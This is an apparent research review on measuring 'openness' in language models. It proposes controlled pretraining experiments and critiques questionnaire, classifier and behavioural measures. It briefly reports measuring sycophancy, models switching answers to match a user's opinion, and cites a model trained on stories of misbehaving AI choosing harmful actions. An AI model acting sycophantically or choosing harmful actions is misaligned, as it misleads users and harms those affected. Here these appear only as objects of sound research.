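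## A study that would separate the causes

A high openness score could come from the content of the training corpus, its register (the style typical of a kind of text), post-training, a biased classifier or social desirability. Because a single score is consistent with all five, researchers would have to vary the corpus themselves and measure openness in several ways to tell them apart.

### What each cause predicts

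| Cause | Base models | Tuned models | Questionnaire | Text classifier | Facets of openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the corpus | Openness rises with the share of encyclopedias, books and news | The rise survives identical post-training | Rises | Rises, even if the same facts are in casual prose | Mostly intellect |
| Register of the corpus | Prose sounds more open as the share of formal text rises | Smaller rise, since post-training teaches its own style | No change | Rises with formal prose only | Resembles intellect |
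| Post-training | No difference between corpora | All shift together, up or down with the choice of examples | Shifts | Shifts | Depends on the examples |
| Classifier bias | Prose scores high | Prose scores high | No change | High, but human raters disagree | Depends on the classifier's cues |
| Social desirability | Little effect | Strong effect | High, along with other admired traits | Little change | Both |

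Content and register are the hardest to separate, because an encyclopedia article has both informative content and a formal style. The table lists a rise in questionnaire scores under content because the corpus explanation predicts one. Of the explanation's predictions, this is the most likely to fail, because encyclopedias contain almost no self-descriptions for a model to learn from.

### Four training corpora

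The main experiment needs models trained from scratch, because a finished model has probably already learned from Wikipedia. In *Register Always Matters* (2025), Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues show that this is practical. They used a classifier to sort English web pages by register, then trained a separate model on each of 12 registers, including news, forum discussion, opinion, and a group of wikis and information sites. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on up to 100 billion tokens.

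They tested knowledge and reasoning, not personality, but their results matter for the design of this study. The news model was among the worst performers, and nearly all the models trained on a single register did worse than one trained on the full mixture. A weak model's answers are more random, which would make its openness score less reliable, so it is safer to vary the share of encyclopedias, books and news within a mixture than to train a model on only one of them.

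Four corpora of 100 billion tokens would be enough:

| Corpus | First 70 billion tokens | Other 30 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web only | Web pages | More web pages |
| Original | The same web pages | Encyclopedias, books and news, 10 billion tokens each |
| Formal rewrite | The same web pages | The same facts, which a language model has rewritten in formal prose |
| Casual rewrite | The same web pages | The same facts, which that model has rewritten in casual prose |

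Researchers would mix the two parts evenly throughout training, since text that comes later seems to have more influence. They would also remove news and encyclopedic pages from the web text, including the many copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites.

Wikipedia is too small to supply 10 billion tokens, so the model would have to train on its articles about four times. Myntti and colleagues cite evidence that up to four passes do little harm. The web-only corpus should repeat an equal amount of its own text, so that repetition can't explain a difference in openness.

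### The same facts in a casual style

The rewriting could follow the method in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (Velasco and Roque, 2025). They had a language model simplify two billion tokens of educational web pages, then trained small models from scratch on either the original or the simplified text. The rewriting model tended to summarise long documents, so they gave it one paragraph at a time. If a simplified paragraph was much shorter or longer than the original, they dropped it from both versions.

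By an automatic measure, 79 per cent of the simplified paragraphs were at least 80 per cent similar in meaning to the originals. Some details were still lost. For example, one simplified paragraph leaves out that the writer is sitting in an office. The simplified text was also shorter, at 1.71 billion tokens compared with 2.00 billion. With the same token budget, a model would go through it 1.17 times as often as the original, so the rewriting instructions for an openness experiment should ask for equal length.

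Velasco and Roque asked for shorter sentences and more common words, but simple prose isn't necessarily casual. The casual corpus also needs contractions, "you", and the loose phrasing of a forum post. The text should not become more enthusiastic. "Rainbows are just sunlight bouncing around in raindrops" changes only the style, but "I love how rainbows work" adds a curious narrator, and a higher openness score could then come from the narrator rather than the casual style. Human raters should check a sample for added enthusiasm before training begins.

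The study uses a formal rewrite because the rewriting model has its own style, which probably includes some of an assistant's habits. If the casual rewrite were compared with the original, the effect of those habits would be mixed with the effect of making the text casual. Comparing the two rewrites largely avoids this problem because the same model wrote both.

### One post-training recipe

After pretraining, researchers would copy each base model and give all the copies the same post-training, so that each resulting assistant could be compared with its own base model. If models trained on different corpora score differently on openness before post-training but not afterwards, the corpus can't explain why chatbots score high.

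Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied the origin of 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a choice is worded. They took two existing models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tuned each one separately on each model's instruction data, with three random seeds per combination. They chose this design because they considered it "costly and unrealistic" to train one model on several corpora and then tune every version identically. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their instruction data.

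If openness behaves like these biases, the result suggests that its main cause is pretraining rather than post-training. But OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text, so the study can't attribute the similarity to the text. Comparing models that differ only in their training text would isolate its effect.

Using a single post-training recipe would limit the study, because the choice of examples can determine whether post-training raises or lowers openness. Tuning a few of the base models with a second recipe would show how much the result depends on that choice.

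### Three measures of openness

Research on political leaning offers a good model for the questionnaire. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used 239 policy statements from European voting guides. Each had six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a statement with the opposite meaning. The researchers combined each version with 12 prompt wordings and drew 30 answers per combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement (6 × 12 × 30).

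The same method would suit openness, with separate sets of items for intellect and for aesthetic interest. Researchers would need as many reversed versions of each item as positive ones to balance the wording exactly. Items on conscientiousness and emotional stability would help detect social desirability.

Small base models often fail to give a valid answer, which is one reason Ceron and colleagues got an unclear result for Pythia-12B, an older open model. It is better to read the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers, as some personality studies do. Researchers should also set a consistency test in advance, because a model that agrees equally with "I am curious" and "I am not curious" has no usable questionnaire score.

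Researchers should train the text classifier on answers from people who responded to the same prompts as the models and also took a personality test. They would then check it on people it has not seen and on text from the models' training corpora. Ceron and colleagues did the equivalent for politics by labelling 200 documents from the corpus behind Olmo 3. Such checks can reveal uneven errors. Their classifier found 75 per cent of right-leaning news articles but only 59 per cent of left-leaning ones, which would distort any estimate of the balance between them.

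Human raters would read the models' prose without knowing which corpus or kind of training each model had. They would rate the prose separately for intellect, aesthetic interest and formality. If the classifier's openness scores follow the raters' formality scores more closely than their intellect scores, the classifier is measuring style.

Openness is hard to judge from a short passage, so each passage needs several raters. If the ratings of any two people correlate at $r$, the reliability of the average of $k$ raters is

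$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With a modest correlation of 0.3 between raters, eight raters would give a reliability of 2.4 ÷ 3.1 = 0.77, which is enough to compare groups of models.

The prompts should include some that call for explanations, such as how a rainbow forms, because encyclopedic text probably has little influence on answers to prompts like "My hobbies are".

### How many training runs

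Two training runs on the same corpus produce somewhat different models. A number called the seed fixes the random starting values and the order of the text, and changing it can change the openness score. To compare two corpora, researchers need several runs of each. The number of runs per corpus is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs on the same corpus and $\delta$ is the difference they want to detect. The value 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of size $\delta$. For a spread of 0.15 and a difference of 0.2 on a five-point scale,

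$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.0225}{0.04} \approx 8.8$$

which means nine runs per corpus, or ten with a correction for such small groups. Asking each model more questions can't replace these runs, because it measures the same model more precisely without showing how another run would have turned out.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the assumed spread. If the spread were 0.30 instead of 0.15, each corpus would need 36 runs. The 0.15 figure matches the spread among Wang and colleagues' 11 variants, but those all started from the same base model and differed in training text as well as by chance. Nobody seems to have measured the spread in openness between models trained from scratch on the same text.

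Results for gender bias suggest that the variation between training runs could be large. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which compares BERT models trained with different seeds, one bias measure averaged 0.45 with a spread of 0.11. The spread would have been about 0.05 if the pretraining seed made no difference. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that two runs' bias scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.60. A model's character may therefore vary between runs even when its general ability is much the same.

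*PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty pretraining runs, found a few outliers whose training loss jumped suddenly. Researchers should decide beforehand how to identify and replace such runs, or they might be tempted to discard runs with inconvenient openness scores.

Nine runs on each of the four corpora would require 36 base models. Myntti and colleagues used about 11,000 GPU hours per model, so pretraining would take roughly 400,000. That is expensive, but there is precedent for it. Models of 6.9 billion parameters would give more reliable answers, but Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 Nvidia H100 hours for each model of that size and did not have the budget to repeat their runs with other seeds.

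Nine runs may not be enough to show that post-training changes the effect of the corpus. That question compares two differences, so it involves more noise. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of base models and their tuned copies across runs, the required number is

$$n_{\text{interaction}} = 2\,(1 - \rho)\,n$$

With no correlation, each corpus would need about 18 runs. With a correlation of 0.5, nine would do.

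### Models that already exist

Before training new models, researchers could give a personality test to existing ones. The best collection is from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,050 models trained on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes of up to a billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination. The team released both the models and the corpora. Testing the models would take very little compute compared with the whole project, which used about 820,000 H100 hours.

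Several of the corpora are variants of Dolma 1.7, an earlier corpus from Ai2, and one of these leaves out Reddit. A defender of the corpus explanation might argue that casual conversation in OPT's training data dilutes the influence of intellectual text. If so, models trained without Reddit should sound more open. Another variant leaves out Flan, a collection of tasks with answers, and could show whether assistant-like examples in pretraining affect openness. Three more corpora blend Dolma with filtered web pages in different proportions, which would show whether openness changes steadily with the proportion of web pages.

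None of the variants removes only Wikipedia, books or news, so *DataDecide* can't test the conjecture directly. Its three seeds also limit what researchers could detect. Solving the sample-size formula for the difference gives

$$\delta = 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 2.8 \times 0.15 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{3}} \approx 0.34$$

so a comparison between two of the corpora would probably miss a difference of 0.2. The small models may also answer a questionnaire almost at random. Magnusson and colleagues found that, in small models, the probability of an answer often predicts later performance better than whether the answer is right, which is another reason to score probabilities.

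Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) released larger models in *open-sci-ref-0.02*. They used one recipe to train models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on nine corpora, with up to a trillion tokens for some corpora. One corpus, Comma-0.1, contains only human-written text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. Another, MixtureVitae, includes many instructions and reasoning examples, so base models trained on it may already respond somewhat like an assistant. Because the corpora differ in many ways, a gap in openness between models trained on two of them would not show which kind of text caused it.

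*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes 26 models of two billion parameters that differ only in their pretraining data, which is in Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. Some were trained on web pages in their own language and others on machine translations of English text. Testing these models could show whether a result holds outside English, but not whether encyclopedias cause it.

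The *PolyPythias* models include nine extra seeds for each model size from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained on the same corpus, according to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025). Scoring their prose would replace the assumed spread of 0.15 with a measured one, at least for small models. This should probably be the project's first step.

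### A model trained on old books and newspapers

One existing pair of models comes close to the contrast in the conjecture. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin", talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, which has the same design but learned from ordinary web pages. If books and news make a model open, the old-text model should score higher on openness than its twin.

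A higher score could still have several explanations. About a century of changes in language and opinion separates the two corpora, and a classifier trained on recent prose may mistake old-fashioned wording for openness. Much of the old text also contains scanning errors. In Levine and colleagues' tests, models trained on uncorrected scans were only 30 per cent as efficient as those trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. With only one model of each kind, the difference could also be due to chance.

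A lower or equal score would be harder to explain by the corpus, since few corpora contain more books and newspapers than this one. That result wouldn't be decisive, because scanning errors in the text could make the model's answers more random.

The comparison works only for the base models. Levine and colleagues tuned the old-text model on etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works, and then used Anthropic's Claude to judge its answers, so the resulting chatbot's openness could come from Claude's preferences.

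### What a correlation with the corpus can show

Researchers could also score samples from many corpora for openness and compare those scores with the scores of the models trained on each corpus. Ceron and colleagues did this for politics. They chose three model families whose corpora do not overlap and measured how much the documents and the models supported eight policies, such as a larger welfare state. The average correlation between the models' positions and those of their training data was .88.

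That figure is weaker evidence that models absorb the views in their corpus than it seems, because the pretraining corpora also correlated with one another at an average of .96. A model's positions would therefore probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues also say that the correlation does not establish cause. An openness study would need corpora that clearly differ in openness, and it should check whether each model resembles its own corpus more than it resembles the others.

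*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) took the more direct approach of changing the text. It continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on six partisan corpora from news and social media. Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right, though most shifts were small.

Part of this design would also work well for studying openness. Left-leaning and right-leaning news share a register, so any difference in their effects must come from something else. Researchers could collect forum posts and essays by people with high openness scores and by people with low ones. If only the writers' openness matters, the two sets of forum posts should have different effects. If only register matters, essays and forum posts should have different effects, whoever wrote them.

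### Checkpoints and individual documents

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) lists several model families with public checkpoints, including OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and Pythia. Researchers could measure openness at each checkpoint to see when it appears. If it rises before post-training, post-training can't be its only source. A rise when the developers start using more encyclopedic text would fit the corpus explanation.

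The timing of a change can mislead, however, because developers often change the learning rate and the mixture of text at the same point, and the model gets better at answering questions as training continues. Tice and colleagues found that their model trained on stories of badly behaved AI became much less likely to choose harmful actions during about the first 8.4 billion tokens of a late training stage, although the share of such stories had not changed.

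Researchers can also use the persona-vector method to look for an internal pattern for openness at each checkpoint. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* notes that the method works only once a model can write coherent text that shows the trait, so a pattern may exist before the method can find it. Even if a pattern appears early, the model may not score high on openness.

Data attribution goes further back and estimates which training documents made an answer more likely. One method, the influence function, approximates what would happen if a document $z$ counted slightly more in training. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$,

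$$I(z) = \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p(z)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's internal numbers, each $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to change them to make a text more probable, and $H$ describes how sensitive the training loss is to changes in $\theta$. A positive value means that giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more likely.

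To study openness, researchers would apply this method to answers such as "strongly agree" in response to "I am curious about many different things", and compare the average influence per token of encyclopedias, books, news and forum posts. They should subtract the influence on "strongly disagree", because a model learns only how to answer questionnaires from some documents. If forum posts and memoirs had most of the influence, the model's self-description would probably not come from encyclopedias.

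Attribution estimates the effect of small changes to a finished model. It can't reliably predict how a model trained without encyclopedias would behave, since that model might learn the same thing from other text. Attribution is a good way to find documents worth testing in a new training run.

### Results that would refute the explanation

Researchers should publish their criteria before training begins. A reasonable threshold is a 0.2-point difference in openness between the models trained on the original encyclopedias, books and news and those trained only on web pages. This threshold is lenient, because Llama-3-8B would need to gain more than 0.8 points to reach an openness score of 4.0.

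With nine runs per corpus and a spread of 0.15, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference is about 0.15. If the measured difference were zero, the true one would probably lie between −0.15 and 0.15, a range that excludes 0.2. A measured difference of 0.1 would be inconclusive, because the range would be −0.05 to 0.25, which includes both zero and 0.2.

The following results would count against the explanation:

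- **No rise in the prose of base models.** If blind raters' openness scores rule out a difference of 0.2, the claim about how models write is false for models of this kind.
- **No rise in questionnaire scores.** The same result on the balanced questionnaire would refute the claim about how models describe themselves, even if their prose did sound more open.
- **A rise with the formal rewrite but not with the casual one.** Training text would still matter, but through its style and not because its content is intellectual.
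- **A rise that disappears after post-training.** The explanation might then hold for base models, but not for the assistants that people use.
- **A rise that only the classifier detects.** If the raters find the prose more formal but no more open, the classifier is at fault.

A null result is informative only if the measures can detect openness. Researchers could check this with three extra models, each trained on a corpus in which 1 per cent of the text is people describing their own curiosity. If these models scored no higher than the others, the questionnaire or the models would be too weak for the test.

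Even a positive result might not explain a high openness score in a model with a corpus like LLaMA's. The experimental corpora contain 30 per cent encyclopedias, books and news, while Wikipedia and books made up 9 per cent of LLaMA's training data. If the effect is proportional to the share, a rise of 0.2 points at 30 per cent would shrink to 0.06 at 9 per cent. Explaining a high score would therefore require a much larger rise than the minimum the experiment is designed to detect.

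## What an openness score from a model's outputs shows

Until someone runs such a study, researchers will keep publishing openness scores for models whose training they can't vary. People often read such a score as a fact about the model's character, but it can support three different claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model's prose sounds open | Ratings of its text and of people's answers to the same prompts, from raters who don't know who wrote what |
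| The model describes itself as open | Answers that agree across differently worded items, prompts and repeated runs |
| The model behaves openly | Choices in tasks where it could seek information or revise a view |

One claim can be true without the others. For example, a chatbot might agree on a questionnaire that it is curious about many different things, and answer a question about a dying houseplant with an elegant essay on light and soil, but never ask how often the owner waters the plant.

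### How open the prose sounds

Hilliard and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models'. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich (2025) made that comparison in *Who are you, ChatGPT?*, using questions from 175 Reddit communities. They collected people's replies of 100 to 300 words and had six models reply to some of the same questions. A classifier trained on Reddit discussions then estimated how likely each reply was to show high openness.

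People's replies averaged 0.425, and the models' averages ran from 0.440 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.484 for Mixtral 8x22B. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich call the models' scores slightly higher. Measured against the spread among the human replies, which was 0.061, the gaps are

$$\frac{0.440 - 0.425}{0.061} \approx 0.25 \qquad \frac{0.484 - 0.425}{0.061} \approx 0.97$$

A quarter of a standard deviation is a small gap, but Mixtral's gap is not small. Llama 3.3 had an even larger gap in agreeableness, about 1.7 standard deviations, which was the largest for that trait.

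The models were prompted to "behave like several social media users", so the scores measure how open the models sound when they imitate Reddit users. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich also say it is unclear whether the scores capture anything about the models beyond patterns of style.

Human readers seem to get a similar impression. In a November 2026 study described in Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, Körner, Osterholz and Egloff asked 70 people and seven language models to describe themselves in German. The models included ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama-3. Both the people and the models filled in questionnaires and answered open questions about their interests, hopes for the future and how they behave under stress. Each model did this ten times, which gave 70 texts by models and 70 by people.

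Ten people and six chatbots then rated the writers' personalities from the texts. The human raters tended to score the models' texts higher than the human ones on every trait examined, including openness and especially emotional stability. On the questionnaires, the models scored higher than the people on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. The university doesn't list openness among those differences, so the models may have seemed more open in their texts but not in their questionnaire answers.

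Higher ratings on every trait suggest that readers were responding to a good general impression of the texts rather than to curiosity in particular. Style may have contributed to the ratings. The models' texts contained more articles and prepositions, while people wrote more about leisure, feelings and relationships. Open bloggers also used more articles and prepositions than other bloggers, though they wrote in English. But the study didn't vary style separately, so it can't show that these words raised the openness ratings.

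The raters' opinions of chatbots may have affected the scores too. When asked whether a person or a model had written each text, the human raters were right 83 per cent of the time, often because the models' answers were long, stilted or technical. Someone who recognises a chatbot's text may rate it as calm and knowledgeable because they expect chatbots to be that way. The choice of rater also affects the scores, since the chatbot raters gave the human writers higher openness ratings than the human raters did.

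### Whether the self-description is consistent

Serapio-García and colleagues argue for taking questionnaire scores seriously. They gave 18 models both a 300-item Big Five test and the BFI, along with 11 questionnaires on related matters such as aggression and creativity. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* describes their work, now published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, as the first scientifically validated personality test framework for chatbots.

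Calculating correlations requires varied answers, so the researchers had each model answer as if it were many different people. In every prompt, they told the model to match a short self-description, such as that of someone who likes to remodel homes. They used 50 descriptions, five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale, for a total of 1,250 combinations.

The researchers then checked whether the two Big Five tests agreed. A profile that scores high on openness in one test should score high on openness in the other, and this correlation should be clearly stronger than the correlations between different traits. They required an average lead of at least 0.40:

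| Model | Correlation between the two tests for the same trait | Lead over correlations between different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |

These are averages over all five traits. Every base model failed, which is a serious problem for testing the corpus explanation with questionnaires, because only base models give answers not shaped by post-training. Small tuned models did better on some traits than others. In Flan-PaLM 8B, the two neuroticism scores correlated above 0.80, but the two openness scores correlated below 0.40.

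In the larger tuned versions of PaLM and Llama 2, openness also correlated with two creativity scales, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.84. A valid openness score should show this pattern, because openness and creativity are correlated in people. But the creativity scales are also questionnaires, which measure how confident respondents are in their creativity and how much it matters to their identity. The correlations therefore show that when a model plays a curious character, its answers also describe that character as creative. They don't test whether the model produces anything original.

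### Self-description against behaviour

Han and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with what models did. They gave 12 tuned models tasks adapted from psychology, which produced five measures:

- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- Stereotyping: the model pairs names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
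- Overconfidence: the model answers factual questions and states its confidence, which the researchers compare with its accuracy.
- Inconsistency: the model reviews its answer and states its confidence again.
- Sycophancy: the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion, and may switch sides.

For each model, the researchers estimated how the Big Five traits and self-regulation related to each measure, and compared the direction of each relationship with findings about people. About 24 per cent of the relationships were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent had the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

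Openness did no better than the other traits. Of its 60 links, 19 (about 32 per cent) were significant, and eight of those (42 per cent) were in the same direction as in people. When the researchers pooled all the models, higher openness went with less stereotyping and less sycophancy, as it does in people. These two results are encouraging, but they come from a set of 30 pooled links, of which one or two would probably reach significance by chance.

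None of these tasks tests open behaviour very directly. No task gives the model a chance to ask for information. The moral dilemmas come closest to testing whether a model will revise a view, but the user offers an opinion without a reason. A model that refuses to switch could be thinking independently or could simply be stubborn. A better measure would compare how often a model changes its answer after a good argument and after a bare opinion:

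$$R = P(\text{change} \mid \text{good argument}) - P(\text{change} \mid \text{bare opinion})$$

A model that changes its answer 80 per cent of the time after a good argument and 70 per cent after a bare opinion has an $R$ of 0.10. If the rates are 60 and 10 per cent, $R$ is 0.50. The second model is more open-minded in the useful sense, even though it changes its answer less often.

A test of information-seeking should leave out a fact that the model needs and can't guess, because a model that can already answer has no reason to ask a question. It should also include versions with nothing missing, because a model that asks questions every time may only have learned a habit of asking.

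Other researchers have also found that a model's description of itself is a poor guide to its behavior. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits and compared the results with known failures. They conclude, for example, that the models' invented facts undermine their description of themselves as precise. Hedrih (2026), in *How steering an AI’s personality changes the way it interacts with others*, describes a study of three models in which agreeableness was the main trait behind cooperation and the other traits had limited influence.

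The link between a model's self-description and its behaviour may be stronger in more capable models. In Han and colleagues' study, the share of links that ran in the same direction as in humans was 43 to 50 per cent for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for the largest Qwen model. Only the largest Qwen model did clearly better than chance. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones could behave more consistently with their self-descriptions.

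### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies included GPT-4o, so the choice of models doesn't explain their disagreement. The model comfortably passed Serapio-García and colleagues' checks, but its 68 per cent result in Han and colleagues' study was within the margin of error of chance.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study compared. Serapio-García and colleagues' validity checks compare questionnaires with other questionnaires, while Han and colleagues compare questionnaires with tasks. A model's questionnaire answers can be consistent with each other and still have little to do with its choices in tasks.

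The studies also differ in how much the openness scores could vary. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that comes from real differences, with spread $\sigma_T$, and not from random error, with spread $\sigma_E$:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Suppose the random error is 0.2 points. If 50 biographies make a model's openness vary by 0.6 points, the reliability is 0.36 ÷ 0.40 = 0.90. If the same model takes the same test as itself under a few ordinary prompts, its openness might vary by only 0.1 points, and the reliability falls to 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.20.

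Low reliability hides real links. If openness truly correlated with some behaviour at 0.5, and the behaviour were measured perfectly, the observed correlation would be

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.90} \approx 0.47 \qquad 0.5 \times \sqrt{0.20} \approx 0.22$$

Han and colleagues used only ordinary prompts for these comparisons, so each model's self-ratings probably varied little, which may explain some of the weak links they found. By the same reasoning, the high reliability that Serapio-García and colleagues found applies to the model playing 50 characters. It doesn't show that the model's score is equally reliable when it has no character to play.

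The studies do conflict on whether assigning a model a personality by prompt changes its behaviour. Serapio-García and colleagues report that when a prompt describes a personality, the social media posts a model writes change to match. Han and colleagues also assigned personalities by prompt, which creates plenty of variation, but found little effect on behaviour. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy. Telling it to be self-controlled raised its self-rated self-control without reliably changing its risk-taking. Han and colleagues call this gap between self-ratings and behaviour the personality illusion.

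Both results can be right if a personality prompt changes a model's wording more easily than its decisions. Serapio-García and colleagues' finding is about social media posts, so it connects a model's self-description with how its writing sounds. It doesn't show whether a model told to be curious would look for more information. Han and colleagues didn't test an openness prompt, so we don't yet know whether openness follows the same pattern as agreeableness and self-control.

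### A job applicant with a chatbot

Hilliard and colleagues worried about applicants who recite a chatbot's answers. For example, an employer might ask for a written reply to "Tell us about something you taught yourself". One applicant submits a fluent account of learning bookbinding, full of reflections on craft and history, and an assessor rates the applicant as very open.

If a chatbot wrote the whole answer from the job advertisement, the wording is no evidence of the applicant's openness, because someone with no interest in books could have submitted the same text. The assessor can infer that the applicant was willing to send it, and can ask the applicant about the bookbinding.

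If the applicant wrote a draft and a chatbot polished it, some evidence of the applicant's personality survives. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite texts by people with known traits, including 2,348 essays whose writers had taken a Big Five test. The meaning stayed much the same, but classifiers' average F1 score for personality fell from 0.658 on the original essays to 0.602 on the rewritten ones. Guessing would give 0.514, so the classifiers lost about two fifths of their advantage over guessing.

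Rewriting also made classifiers more likely to label the writers high in openness, by 0.21 standard deviations, and low in extraversion, by 0.52. In the original essays, open people used slightly more long words, with a correlation of .089. That link was no longer significant after rewriting, perhaps because a chatbot puts long words in everyone's essays. Openness was still linked to the use of "I" and swear words.

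An assessor who reads polished answers will therefore tend to see more openness and be less able to tell who has it. An invented example shows how little a good impression may be worth. Suppose half of all applicants are very open. If $a$ is the share of open applicants whose answers sound open, and $b$ is the share among the others, the probability that an open-sounding answer comes from an open applicant is $a / (a + b)$:

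| Who wrote the answer | Sounds open, if the applicant is open | Sounds open, if not | Probability that the applicant is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 65% | 45% | 59% |
| The applicant, with a chatbot's polish | 68% | 56% | 55% |
| A chatbot alone | 80% | 80% | 50% |

The chatbot's answer sounds open most often, but it is no evidence about the applicant. If half the applicants write their own answers, the other half submit a chatbot's, and the assessor can't tell them apart, the probability that an applicant whose answer sounds open is actually open is 54 per cent, barely better than a guess.

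Trying to spot chatbot-written answers is a risky remedy. Körner and colleagues' human raters misjudged one text in six, even though the texts were unedited self-descriptions. An applicant who writes formally could lose marks for sounding like a chatbot. Sourati and colleagues also warn of the opposite injustice, in which employers favour polished AI-assisted answers over more distinctive ones.

A live conversation gives the assessor more evidence because the applicant has to choose the words, but caution is still sensible. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* describes earlier attempts to infer the Big Five from text as modestly accurate, with better results from longer material such as interview transcripts.

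The assessor can't learn much about the chatbot's general openness from the answer either, because the chatbot is playing the role of a job applicant. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which GPT-5.2 played a chat partner, a shop assistant or a customer, sometimes with an instruction to be open. A second model judged how open it sounded. The role accounted for about 42 per cent of the variation in openness and the instruction for about 25 per cent. With no instruction about personality, GPT-5.2 sounded more open in casual chat than in the shop. An openness score from interview answers describes how a model writes as a job applicant, and the same model may sound quite different when it explains a tax form.

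### Checks before reporting a score

A researcher who wants to report that a model is open can rule out most of these misreadings beforehand:

1. Define the trait and make sure the evidence concerns it. When Prama and colleagues matched developers' documents to personality traits, they counted phrases such as "open-source family" as evidence that the OLMo models are open as opposed to guarded. Openness to ideas is something else.
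2. Give people the same prompts, and compare texts of similar length. If raters or a classifier give higher scores to longer or more formal answers by people too, adjust for this before comparing the models with them.
3. Report the other four traits, which can reveal a generally flattering self-description.
4. Test reliability with the prompt that produced the score.
5. Repeat the measurement in another role and another language, and report the model's exact version. If the score changes a great deal, report the range.
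6. Before ranking models by openness, check that the test can tell them apart. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, treat it as an open question whether Big Five tests capture differences between models at all.
7. Before calling a model curious or open-minded, observe it in tasks where it can ask for a missing fact or respond to a good argument.

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-4o rated itself higher for openness on the BFI than a sample of people rated themselves. That comparison of self-ratings doesn't justify writing that GPT-4o is more open than people are.
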